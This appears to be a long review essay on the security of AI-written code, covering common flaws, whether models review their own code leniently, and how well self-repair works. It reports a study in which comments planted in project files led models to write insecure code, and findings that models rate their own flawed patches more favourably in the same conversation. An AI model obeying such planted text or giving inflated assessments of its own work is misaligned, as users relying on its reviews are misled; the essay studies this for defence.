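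All five agents in Tenzai's test produced a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw when asked to build link previews, which require the server to fetch whatever address a user posts. According to @IT, Tenzai attributes this to the lack of a universal rule for telling legitimate addresses from malicious ones. Placeholders are a general defense against SQL injection, but for link previews the programmer must decide which addresses to refuse, and a reviewer must think of the ones the programmer forgot.

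### Memory errors

The unsafe `malloc` line from the first section looks normal. To see its flaw, a reviewer has to work out how large the product can get, know how many bits the machine uses for sizes, and ask who chooses the count.

Even so, models are fairly good at flagging this type of flaw in their own code. Blain and Noiseux measured 79% recall on programs that were about three quarters C, and the typical flaw in the C programs was an unchecked size calculation. They don't give recall by language, but even if all 19 misses were C programs, the models flagged about 72% of the C programs. The earlier doubts about that test still apply.

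In *Passing the Security Vibe Check*, Archibald and Kaplan of the security team at Databricks, a data company, describe a case where the reviewing model clearly found the right flaw. They used Cursor to have Claude 4 Sonnet write a C program that reads GGUF, a file format for language models. The program took the length of a piece of text from the file, added one and requested that many bytes of memory.

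The length is a 64-bit number, so its largest value is 2⁶⁴ − 1. Adding one to that value makes it wrap around to zero. The program then receives a tiny block of memory and copies far more data into it. A 64-bit machine offers no practical protection here, unlike in the image example, because the attacker just writes that number into the file.

Archibald and Kaplan pasted a general self-review prompt into Cursor, without naming the flaw. The agent searched the code, found the unchecked length and fixed it. They then had Cursor write the program again with specific instructions on safe C, and self-review still found vulnerabilities that the agent had overlooked. In another run, self-review found integer overflows and pointer errors that remained after a Semgrep scan. Nobody counted what the reviews missed, so these examples don't measure how reliable self-review is, but they show that a model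 can do the necessary reasoning when asked to look.

Studies disagree about how often models make these mistakes in the first place. Blain and Noiseux found vulnerabilities in 67% of programs written for memory-allocation prompts and 87% of those for integer arithmetic. But Flood (2026) tested 27 models and coding tools for the security firm IOActive and, in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, rated their memory safety as 100% secure.

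The two studies probably measured different things. Flood names only one memory flaw in his main findings, the double free, where a program releases the same memory twice. He judged the code with automated detectors, and if none of them tested for unchecked multiplication, a program with that flaw would have passed. Only 20 of his 730 prompts concerned memory safety. The Tenzai, DryRun and Theori studies don't help here, because they covered web applications, where programmers rarely manage memory by hand.

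### Secrets

The signing key in the first section's example should be one of the easier flaws to see, because the key is written out in full and the next line uses it to sign a token. The reviewer only needs to know that source code tends to reach more people than its owner intended.

Secrets are more difficult when the code resembles the safe version:

```python
# Uses a known key if the server's settings do not supply one
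key = os.environ.get("SIGNING_KEY", "change-this-secret")
token = sign(user_id, key)
```

This program looks for the key in the server's settings, which is good practice. If the operator forgot to set one, it uses a default key written in the code, which anyone who has seen the code can use. Nothing fails, so an ordinary test won't reveal the problem. A reviewer can recommend that the program refuse to start without a key, but can't tell from the code whether the running system is exposed.

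Help Net Security reports that DryRun found hard-coded fallback secrets in all three agents' versions of the browser game. In Theori's study, secrets accounted for 11 of the 23 critical findings in the small applications, though that category also includes weak password storage, so not all 11 were leaked keys. The study's chart shows 18 findings about secrets and credentials in the small applications and none in the large rewrite. A plausible reason is that the older product being rewritten already had a proper way of storing keys, while a model starting from nothing has to invent one.

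A secret can also be weak because the model made it up. Infinum noticed that Gemini kept producing keys with similar wording, such as `change_this_to_something_long_and_random_12345`. Infinum describes a plausible attack, which it did not carry out, where someone collects common keys from several models and tries them on many AI-built sites without seeing their code. Some of the keys were in configuration files, which a reviewer given only the program code would not see.

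A limited search in October 2026 found no self-review rate for hard-coded credentials. Xint suggests that models write them because quick-start guides, which are common in training data, are full of placeholder keys. That habit may not make models overlook the keys in review, since unchecked `malloc` calls are also common in training data and models flagged most of those when asked. Self-review is probably well suited to finding a key written out next to the line that uses it, but less suited to finding a fallback key.

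### Access control and business rules

Access control decides which users may see or change what. This function returns a customer's order from an online shop:

```python
def get_order(user, order_id):
    order = db.find_order(order_id)
    if user.role == "shopper" and order.owner != user.id:
        raise PermissionError
    return order
```

On its own, the function looks safe because it stops shoppers from opening each other's orders. The code may be fine if all other accounts belong to shop staff, but if independent sellers can sign up too, any seller can read every customer's order. A reviewer therefore needs the list of roles, which is probably in another file, and the rule about what sellers may see, which may not be written down anywhere.

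Codex made essentially this mistake in Tenzai's test. According to @IT, the shop Codex built checked who owned an order when a shopper requested it, but skipped the check for every other role. The agents managed simple permissions reasonably well but failed as the rules became more complex, even when the prompt explained them in detail.

Some access-control flaws are much easier to see. In another of Tenzai's applications, Claude Code wrote a delete function that checked ownership for logged-in users but skipped all checks for everyone else. The first application Infinum tested let people choose their own role when they registered, so anyone could become an administrator by changing "user" to "admin" in the request. A reviewer could catch either flaw by reading one function, since hardly any application would want that behaviour.

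Theori's results suggest that permissions become harder to get right as an application grows. Authorization flaws, which mostly let users reach data beyond their permissions, made up 22 of 196 findings in the small applications (11%) and 66 of 238 in the large rewrite (28%). Xint gives the example of a user who manages one message board and can also edit another.

Part of that increase arises because flaws that let an attacker overload the server made up 36% of the findings in the small applications but only 9% in the large one, which raises the share of everything else. Excluding those flaws, the share of authorization flaws still rises from 18% to 31%. The raw counts also differ widely, with 22 authorization flaws across the 27 small applications and 66 in the single large one. But the large application was also a rewrite of existing code, so size isn't the only difference.

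Business rules depend even more on knowledge from outside the code. A line that correctly multiplies price by quantity is still a vulnerability if a customer can order minus three items. Tenzai deliberately did not tell the agents that quantities must be positive, and four of the five accepted negative orders. Three of the five also let sellers list products at negative prices. In DryRun's browser game, all three agents wrote servers that accepted scores and balances from the player's computer without checking them.

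A reviewer could catch these flaws by asking what a dishonest customer or player would try. This is harder in self-review because the model checks the code against the same incomplete request it wrote the code from. If the request didn't mention negative quantities, the model has to think of them itself, which it failed to do when it wrote the code.

### Protections that nobody wrote

Many of the flaws in these studies consist of missing code. None of Tenzai's 15 applications had proper protection against cross-site request forgery, where another website makes a logged-in user's browser submit a request. None used the standard security headers, which tell browsers to block certain attacks. Fourteen set no limit on password guesses. Claude Code added a limit in the other, but an attacker could get around it by changing one field in the request.

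A reviewer who goes through the code line by line may not notice that a protection is missing. But most web applications need much the same protections, so a model could find the gaps by comparing the code with a standard checklist. A small reminder also seems to help. For its second application, Infinum asked Gemini Pro to consider security throughout, and the model added limits on login attempts and a set of browser protections.

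It is less clear that a model will apply such protections everywhere they are needed. Infinum's third application, which had the additional AI review, limited the rate of requests to the login and registration pages but not to the functions for creating posts, banning users or deleting accounts.

Usage limits are also hard to judge from code alone. Missing limits and similar weaknesses were the most common type of flaw in Theori's study, with 93 of the 434 findings. A reviewer can see that a page loads every record in the database at once, but whether that is a vulnerability depends on how many records there will be and how many requests the server should handle. Help Net Security notes in its article on Theori that those numbers are often not in the code.

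Tenzai's researchers gave the agents the same prompts and compared three additions: general security instructions, an agent that wrote security requirements into the prompt, and self-review, in which the coding agent checked its own output. According to the AppSec Day Israel programme, these techniques solve "a lot (but not all)" of the issues, but it gives no separate results for self-review or for each type of flaw. If the review mostly added missing headers, it was useful but left the harder permission flaws in place.

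### One file or the whole repository

Some flaws can't be found by reviewing a single file, because the code in it is correct but isn't used everywhere it's needed. In DryRun's study, every codebase contained code for limiting how often a client could call the server, but no agent had connected it to the application. A reviewer who read only that file would see a working limiter. The agents also wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests in the browser game, but didn't apply it to the WebSocket connections, which stay open for live play.

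Seeing only part of the code can also produce false alarms. Suppose a function deletes a user's account without checking permissions. In many applications, shared code has already made that check before the function runs. A reviewer who can't see the shared code has to guess, and will either flag many secure functions or pass some vulnerable ones.

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had Claude Code review nine Python scripts one at a time. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had written the scripts, so Claude Code was not reviewing its own work. After duplicates were merged, the review had found 17 types of problem, including unchecked web addresses, unsafe file paths, requests without a time limit and loops that might never end. A reader can see almost all of these problems in the script itself.

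The count of 45 findings is much less informative. The prompt asked for no more than five per script, and there were nine scripts, so Claude Code evidently reported the maximum every time. The list includes unused code and overly broad error handling, which are hardly vulnerabilities in themselves. Kahn and Hastings conclude that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities, but they had no independent way to check this. The absence of hard-coded passwords from the list isn't informative either, because the prompt for the email script had told the models to read credentials from a separate file.

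Self-review can also miss older flaws if it covers only the latest change. In DryRun's browser game, Claude Code left a destructive function open to users who hadn't logged in. The flaw appeared in the first pull request and was still there at the end of the project. A self-review limited to new code could have caught it only in that first pull request. Help Net Security reports that DryRun recommends scanning both individual pull requests and the full codebase, because each method finds flaws that the other misses.

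An agent that can read the whole repository can check whether the limiter is connected and whether shared code protects the delete function, but it won't necessarily check every rule. Suppose an application has four roles and 300 functions that users can call. A reviewer who judged 99% of the 1,200 combinations of role and function correctly would still get about 12 wrong. In Theori's large rewrite, the AI had an existing codebase to work from and the explicit goal of making it more secure, yet the result still contained 66 authorization flaws. The AI was rewriting the code rather than reviewing it, though, and Theori doesn't say how many flaws the rewrite removed.

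Even the full repository may not show whether sellers are employees, how much traffic to expect or which key the live server uses. A team could give the reviewing model a table of each role's permissions. The model could then compare the code with the intended rules, which it can't do when the code under review is the only record of them.

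## Does a model judge its own code more leniently than other code?

Even when given the intended rules, a model might judge its own code leniently, as people often do. The claim that models are poor judges of their own code could mean that they rate it above equally good code from elsewhere, that they miss more vulnerabilities in it, or that they are worse at repairing those vulnerabilities, even when someone points them out.

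Any of these can be true without the others. A model could rate its own code generously and still notice every vulnerability in it. A model that shows no favouritism could still do badly on its own code because the flaws in it are hard to spot.

### The claimed blind spot in self-repair

After their detection test, Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all 369 vulnerable programs, named the type of weakness in each, and asked for a fixed version. Each model succeeded least often on the programs it had written itself. Gong and colleagues call this a "blind spot" and compare it to the way human programmers overlook weaknesses in their own code.

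| Repairing model | Own programs repaired | Other models' programs repaired | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 of 91 (54.9%) | 170 of 278 (61.2%) | 6.2 points | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 of 92 (30.4%) | 95 of 277 (34.3%) | 3.9 points | 0.50 |

The p-values come from a standard test for comparing two proportions, applied to the published counts. Neither gap is statistically significant. If GPT-4 were equally good at repairing both groups, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 30% of the time. For GPT-3.5, it would happen about half the time.

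Both models did worst on their own code, but with only four writers, this would happen by chance about once in 16 experiments if all the code were equally easy to repair.

A real gap could still exist. A study would need roughly 1,000 programs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points, and GPT-4 had only 91 of its own programs to repair.

Other results in the same paper don't fit the idea that models are generally blind to flaws in their own code. In the detection test, GPT-3.5 was most accurate on its own code (47.9%, against 42.1% for the other models' code), and GPT-4 was about equally accurate on both. With five rounds of repair and scanner feedback, GPT-4 fixed 85.5% of its own vulnerable programs and 77.4% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 fixed 65.9% of its own and 67.6% of GPT-4's.

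The scanner experiment used fewer tasks and a different measure of success, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table. Still, GPT-4 did better on its own code here, which would be odd if it had a serious problem with repairing that code.

There is also a reason to expect a small gap even if authorship makes no difference. A model repairing its own vulnerable program is always working on a task it has just got wrong. When it repairs another model's program, the task may be one that it would have got right.

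### Four models judging each other

To separate leniency from difficulty, researchers need several models to review both their own and each other's code. The 79% recall that Blain and Noiseux measured can't separate the two, because each model reviewed only its own programs. *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds of review, using four older open-weight models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

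The models wrote C programs for simple tasks. The researchers kept the 89 tasks for which all four programs compiled, a total of 356 programs, and tested whether each program worked. They used Infer, a static analyzer from Meta, to search for memory errors and similar flaws, and checked its alerts by hand. Each model then judged all the programs without being told which model had written each one.

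Dolcetti and colleagues found no self-preference. The published rates imply that Llama 3 70B approved 75 of its own 89 programs as correct, compared with an average of 65 from each of the other models. But it also wrote the best code, with 58 working programs compared with an average of 48 for the others. *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on measuring bias in models that act as judges, warns that a judge may give its own output higher scores because that output is better.

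*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures a judge's leniency by averaging the difference between its verdict and the test result for each program. Llama 3 70B approved 17 more of its own programs than actually worked. The average excess for other models' programs was also 17, so Llama was too lenient overall but did not favor its own code.

Llama 3 70B looks worse when judged on whether it misses errors in its own code rather than whether it prefers that code. It approved 24 of its own 31 wrong programs (77%) but only 71 of the 124 wrong programs from other models (57%). However, Mixtral approved 27 of the same 31 programs (87%), so the mistakes in Llama 3 70B's code were evidently hard for another model to spot too. The other two judges' results are not very informative, because Gemma approved almost everything and Llama 3 8B rejected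 almost everything.

All four models reviewed each of the 25 vulnerabilities, including the model that had written it. Models flagged their own vulnerabilities in 11 of 25 reviews (44%) and other models' vulnerabilities in 32 of 75 (43%). So there is no sign that models missed more vulnerabilities in their own code, though the sample is small and many of the correct answers came from Gemma, which flagged nearly all code as vulnerable.

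The repair results support the blind-spot idea more, at least for ordinary bugs. Three of the four models had their lowest success rate on their own broken programs. With every writer and repairer weighted equally, models fixed about 29% of their own broken programs and 38% of the others'. This difference is of borderline statistical significance.

Much of this gap, though, could arise because a model's own broken programs all come from tasks it has already failed. Llama 3 70B repaired 69% of Gemma's 48 broken programs and 52% of its own 31. Since it had failed only 31 tasks, it must have already solved at least 17 of the 48 that Gemma failed.

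The same study can't show whether models are worse at repairing their own *vulnerabilities*. After six rounds with Infer's alerts, 39 alerts remained across all the combinations, and only one was a real vulnerability.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

In both studies, the reviewing model was given the code in a new conversation. But people who use coding assistants often ask for a security check in the same conversation, which still contains the request, the draft and perhaps the model's explanation of its design.

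In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, produce work and then rate it, either in the same response or in the next turn of the conversation. For comparison, each model also rated the same work in a fresh conversation, where the prompt presented it as coming from an unspecified source.

In one experiment, GPT-5 rated its own patches for real software issues, and the project's tests showed which patches worked. In a fresh conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

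So GPT-5 got worse at judging its own code only when that code appeared in the conversation as its earlier answer.

To test security, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the project files, written as if by maintainers, that asked for unsafe code such as SQL injection patterns or insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied. The models generally rated these patches as less risky when still in the conversation in which they had written them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when still in that conversation.

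This is fairly direct evidence of leniency, but unlike in normal self-review, the model wrote the flaw because a comment asked for it. It may judge requested code more kindly than code with an accidental flaw. All the patches were also insecure, so the test can't show how often the stricter reviewer in the fresh conversation would have wrongly flagged secure code.

The bias was strongest when the model had written the code itself and the code was still in its original place in the conversation. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code usually moved its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Inserting another model's patch into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it also had a much weaker effect, or none. Khullar and colleagues take these results to mean that models recognise their own answers in some way. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason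 did not consistently reduce the bias.

If a team tests a model on a fixed set of programs by other people and then has it review code it wrote earlier in the same conversation, the model will probably do worse than it did on the test. Khullar and colleagues studied only short exchanges, so the size of the effect in a long coding session is unknown.

### Does starting afresh help?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 finds more errors in its own work by reviewing it in a new conversation. The model produced 30 pieces of work, ten of them Python programs, and Song inserted five errors into each. Claude then reviewed each piece once with the full conversation history, twice with that history, or in a new session with only the finished work.

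| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review with the full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review with the full history | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a *second* review with the history (p = 0.004), but it did not clearly beat a single review (p = 0.26). Its small advantage came from raising fewer wrong complaints, not from finding more errors. The paper's first version claimed a clear win over a single review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that the records for one run might not be genuine model output. The difference would have been significant with that run included.

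Even this result is hard to apply to self-review. Song had inserted the errors, so Claude was not looking for its own mistakes. Each review also ran in a separate process with no shared memory, so the "full history" presumably reached the reviewer as pasted text. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that pasted text is much less likely to trigger the bias than a real earlier turn. Song's test may therefore understate how much a fresh conversation can help.

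A fresh conversation also has a drawback for security, because the old conversation may be the only record of rules such as what sellers are allowed to see. The reviewer could get the requirements without the earlier reasoning. Adding the original request didn't help in Song's experiment and may have hurt (p = 0.057), but few of the errors in that experiment can have depended on permission rules.

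### Using a different model

A different model in a fresh conversation is even more separate from the one that wrote the code, since it also has different training. The best recent comparison, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, is again about ordinary bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 reviewed both their own and each other's draft solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read the draft but not run it.

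| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

Of 33 drafts by Codex, Claude's review fixed five more than Codex's own review did. That difference is too small to be statistically significant, and it could reflect Claude's greater programming skill rather than a blind spot in Codex for its own mistakes. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program. The two reviewers fixed the same number of Claude's failing drafts.

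Across both models' programs, 204 of 232 were correct after self-review and 200 of 232 after review by the other model, so using a second model gave no overall advantage in this experiment. A bigger difference was that Codex broke 13 of Claude's working programs. The prompt required the reviewer to output a final program every time, and Codex sometimes replaced a sound solution with a new one that failed. A weaker second model would be safer as a reviewer if it could only report problems.

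A second model's review helps more if it misses different vulnerabilities from the first model's. Suppose two models each miss 21% of vulnerabilities, as in Blain and Noiseux's test. Together they would miss only about 4% if their misses were independent, but still 21% if they missed exactly the same flaws.

The evidence is mixed, but the flaws that different models can handle clearly overlap a lot. *QuiLL* (2025), which tested models on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, found that nearly all the models correctly explained certain flaws and none could explain certain others. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) gave 56 vulnerabilities to 14 models, and only two were fixed by exactly one model. If any model could fix a real vulnerability, several usually did.

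Different coding agents also tend to make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits an old idea for reliable software, in which several independently written programs vote on the answer. It found that the agents' failures were concentrated in a few families of bug, which recurred across agents and programming languages.

*Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each of five models caught some vulnerable code that others missed. The same was true of copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from chance, or from one model flagging code more readily than another, rather than from knowledge that the others lacked.

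The choice of second model probably matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer or share an architecture, which is a reason to pick a reviewer from another company. But the overlap in wrong answers was also larger among more accurate models, so a second model's review may help less as models improve. These findings come from multiple-choice questions and may not apply to security review.

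### Why a model might do worse on its own code

Gong and colleagues suggest that models "insist" on programming patterns from their training. A model that learned to write `malloc(count * size)` without a check may also miss the flaw when reviewing that line. If so, it would miss the flaw in anyone's code, not only its own. Reviewing the code in a fresh conversation wouldn't help, and using another model would help only if that model had learned different habits.

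The earlier conversation may separately make a model more lenient. A model that has just explained why a design is sound may go on to call it safe when someone asks. Khullar and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this, and starting a fresh conversation should fix most of it. Song also cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open-weight models often failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected identical errors that came from an outside source.

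The flaws a stronger model leaves may also simply be harder to find, so any reviewer of similar ability will miss many of them. Llama 3 70B's wrong programs fit this explanation, because Mixtral did even worse on them than Llama did.

An experiment could tell these causes apart. Researchers would have several models of similar strength write programs for the same tasks, then use working exploits to find which programs were vulnerable. They would add a copy of each vulnerable program with only the flaw fixed. Every model would then review every program and name any flaw it found, once in a fresh conversation and once with the program placed in the conversation as its own earlier answer.

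The most useful test programs would be ones in which two models made the same mistake on the same task. The flaw would be equally hard and familiar to both, so if a model still missed it more often in its own version, authorship would be the likely reason. If that gap appeared only in the conversation where the model wrote the code, the earlier text in that conversation would be the cause.

Researchers could test the other explanations using flaws that only one of the models had written. If the model that wrote them missed them in a fresh conversation but equally capable models caught them, that would suggest habits from training were the cause. If all the models missed them, the flaws would just be hard to find.

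## When a model repairs its own code, is the result safer and does it still work?

A model that has found a vulnerability still has to remove it without breaking the rest of the program. The repair can fix the flaw, fix only part of it, break the program, or fix the flaw while adding a new one.

### Four ways a repair can end

The unsafe item search from the first section joined both the user's name and the search term to the SQL text. A model might rewrite it in any of these ways:

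```python
# 1. Fixed: both values travel separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?",
           (user, term))

# 2. Partly fixed: the user name is still part of the SQL text
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user
           + "' AND name = ?", (term,))

# 3. Broken: quotation marks turn the placeholders into plain text
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '?' AND name = '?'",
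           (user, term))

# 4. Fixed with a new flaw: the owner condition has gone
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = ?", (term,))
```

Version 2 stops attacks through the search box, but someone who registers with the user name `x' OR 'a'='a` would still see other people's items that match the search. Version 3 is safe from injection, but Python's SQLite library raises an error because the query no longer contains placeholders to fill.

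The fault in version 4 is the hardest to catch. The injection flaw is gone and the search works, but it now shows every customer's matching items to anyone who searches. A simple test in which a customer searches for their own item could easily pass.

If a study only counted removed injection flaws, versions 1, 3 and 4 would all get full marks. Version 2 would too if the test attacks came only through the search box. A model could even get a perfect score by deleting the search feature.

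### How often do repairs remove a known flaw?

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) tested repair on 21 short programs in Python, JavaScript, Go and Java, each containing one well-known vulnerability. The prompt asked the model to fix the security vulnerability and return the corrected code. The models had not written these programs, so the test did not measure self-repair. The study used nine open-weight models, including Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the repair results cover seven of them.

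Of 131 repairs, 101 succeeded (77%). The best model fixed 18 of 20 programs (90%) and the worst 11 of 21 (52%). Combining the published results for each type of flaw across languages gives:

| Type of flaw | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Server that lets any website read its responses | 7 of 7 |
| SQL injection | 27 of 28 |
| Hard-coded key | 10 of 11 |
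| Server-side request forgery | 4 of 5 |
| Command injection | 10 of 13 |
| Login token accepted without a signature check | 5 of 7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 5 of 7 |
| Weak password hash | 13 of 21 |
| Loading untrusted data in a format that can run code | 2 of 4 |
| Path traversal (a file name that leads out of its folder) | 6 of 13 |
| Open redirect | 0 of 3 |

Rashidi attributes the pattern to the kind of change each flaw requires. Models do well when they can replace an unsafe call with a standard safe one, as with SQL placeholders, but badly when they have to add a check the original program lacked, such as whether a file path stays inside its folder.

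This fits most of the table, but not all. Fixing server-side request forgery requires an added check, yet models fixed it four times out of five. Fixing weak password hashes requires only a standard library function, and Rashidi lists it among the reliable repairs. It was reliable in Python (6 of 7), but in the other two languages models fixed only 7 of 14.

In 16% of all repairs (about 21 of the 30 failures), the model removed the insecure code without adding the expected defence. In one example from the paper, the repaired program no longer uses the outdated hash function MD5 but stores passwords as plain text, which is worse than the original.

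The success rates depend heavily on how repairs were checked. The check for each flaw used two text patterns and did not involve running the program. One pattern matched the insecure code and the other matched the expected defence. A repair counted as successful if the first pattern no longer matched and the second did.

Such an oracle can be wrong in both directions. It would count a program as fixed if the program called the right function but ignored its result, and it would count a sound but unexpected defence as only a partial fix. The zero for open redirects may therefore be due as much to the pattern as to the models. The best model's 90% is the share of its repairs that look right in the program's text, and some of those may not run.

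Partial fixes can also look convincing to a human reader. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, show a program that unpacks an archive into the folder `/tmp`. An archive can contain a file called `../etc/crontab`, which would land outside that folder and could overwrite a system file. After a CodeQL warning, the model added this line for each file:

```python
member.name = os.path.normpath(member.name).lstrip("/")
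```

The first function tidies up a path and the second removes leading slashes. Neither removes a leading `../`, so the attack still works. A correct repair checks that each file would end up inside `/tmp` and rejects the archive if any would not.

### Self-repair in CoV-Eval

Rashidi's models worked on flaws in other people's code. Mou and colleagues had each of 20 older models repair the vulnerable programs it had written itself. Each model also repaired 477 vulnerable programs written by Codex, with the type of flaw named in the prompt. The table shows eight of the models, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

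| Model | Own programs repaired | Codex programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 58 of 91 (64%) | 57% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 49 of 100 (49%) | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 88 (49%) | 64% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33 of 84 (39%) | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31 of 81 (38%) | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33 of 121 (27%) | 47% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 22 of 85 (26%) | 49% |
| WizardCoder-15B | 9 of 83 (11%) | 32% |

Only Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-14B repaired a larger share of their own programs than GPT-4o did. Seventeen of the 20 models did worse on their own programs than on Codex's, but this isn't good evidence of a blind spot, because most of their own programs came from a more complex set of tasks, and all of them came from tasks the model had already got wrong.

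These results also limit what a model could achieve by reviewing and repairing its own code. By the calculation in the second section, GPT-4o flagged 68 of its 88 vulnerable programs. If it had repaired only those, with the same result on each as before, it would have fixed between 23 and 43 of the 88 (26% to 49%). LLaMA3-8B flagged only 18 of its 85, so it could have fixed at most 21%.

Mistral-7B's first place is surprising, since it solved only 36% of the problems in HumanEval, an ordinary programming test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. With about 90 programs per model, some of its lead may be luck. Some models may also have scored well by cutting out the risky part of a program. VC-Judge would not have detected this, because it only checked whether the original type of flaw was still there. Mou and colleagues also did not test whether the repaired programs worked. VC-Judge agreed with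 human experts on 78% of the repairs the experts checked.

### What happens over many rounds?

If one repair leaves flaws behind, a team might ask the model to revise the code again. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested the effect of ten rounds of revision with no outside evidence given to the model between rounds. They started with ten C and Java programs that several analyzers and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. The programs handled security-critical work such as checking login tokens, building database queries and storing passwords.

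Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o revise each program ten times, each time starting from its previous version. They did this with four kinds of prompt and checked all 400 resulting versions for vulnerabilities, using analyzers and manual review.

| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvements | 67 | 14 |
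| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Prompts that asked for security were clearly the safest, but even they led to about four new flaws per program over the ten rounds. GPT-4o replaced standard encryption functions with its own or called them incorrectly, added layers of protection that did not fit together, and used outdated methods. Only 27% of the rounds with security prompts made the code safer overall. These improvements came mostly in the first three rounds and from simple additions such as input checks.

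Across all four prompts, the versions contained an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first two rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. These averages count a surviving flaw again in every round, which is why they add up to about 1,850 vulnerabilities while the table lists 387 distinct ones.

Shukla and colleagues' averages suggest that flaws accumulate faster in early rounds, although they conclude the opposite. Programs that started with no known flaws averaged about two within the first couple of rounds, then gained only 1.5 between the middle rounds and the last ones. They recommend no more than three rounds in a row without human review, but on these figures many of the flaws would already have appeared by then. Their best-known figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the programs began with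 none.

One program changed in the opposite direction from the SQL example. It started as a secure database function that used placeholders, and the prompts asked only for general improvements. By the second round GPT-4o had simplified the query and dropped the placeholders, and by the fourth it was building queries by joining strings.

The experiment is a poor test of self-repair because the programs had no known vulnerabilities to repair. Every prompt also included a request for changes, while the usual self-review loop stops when the model finds nothing wrong. The results are more relevant to false alarms, which cause a model to rewrite code that was already secure.

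The 100 rewrites made with security prompts introduced 38 flaws. In the second section's example, a self-review caught about 40 vulnerable changes and raised 95 false alarms. If each false alarm led to a rewrite, and those rewrites introduced flaws at the same rate, they would add about 36 new flaws and cancel out most of the benefit. This estimate is very rough, because the ten programs all did delicate work, where a small change can easily create a vulnerability, and a current model may be more careful than GPT-4o. Still, a self-review can leave a codebase no safer even if most of its repairs succeed.

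### Can a warning before writing replace the review?

A security warning in the original prompt avoids the risks of rewriting, because there is no finished program to damage. But the general warning that Blain and Noiseux tested lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, or 10 fewer out of 250.

| Model | Vulnerable without the warning | Vulnerable with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 33 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
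| GPT-4o | 33 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Programs for authentication and encryption improved slightly. The models did much better at reviewing programs, but those results aren't directly comparable because Blain and Noiseux did not ask them to repair the programs they flagged.

A general warning leaves the model to work out which risk matters for the task. Another part of Rashidi's study suggests that models often fail to do this. All 12 programs written to load a secret key read it from the server's settings or a secret store. But of the 14 programs written to set up session cookies in Python, which also requires a key, 11 had the key written in the code. The models could evidently keep keys out of the code, but mostly did so when the prompt was about keys.

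Yan and colleagues tried to supply that missing focus by having models write their own warnings. A model first read the task and listed five weaknesses the code might have, each with a CWE number and a short description. It then received the task again with this list and wrote the program while trying to avoid those weaknesses.

The researchers tested eight models on three sets of Python tasks: SecCodePLT, SecurityEval and CyberSecEval. Code written for each task is prone to one target weakness, and the researchers used CodeQL to check whether the finished program contained it.

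| Programs with the target weakness | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no hints | 15.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o, own hints | 2.6% | 13.2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5, no hints | 7.7% | 12.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5, own hints | 2.4% | 22.3% | 15.6% |

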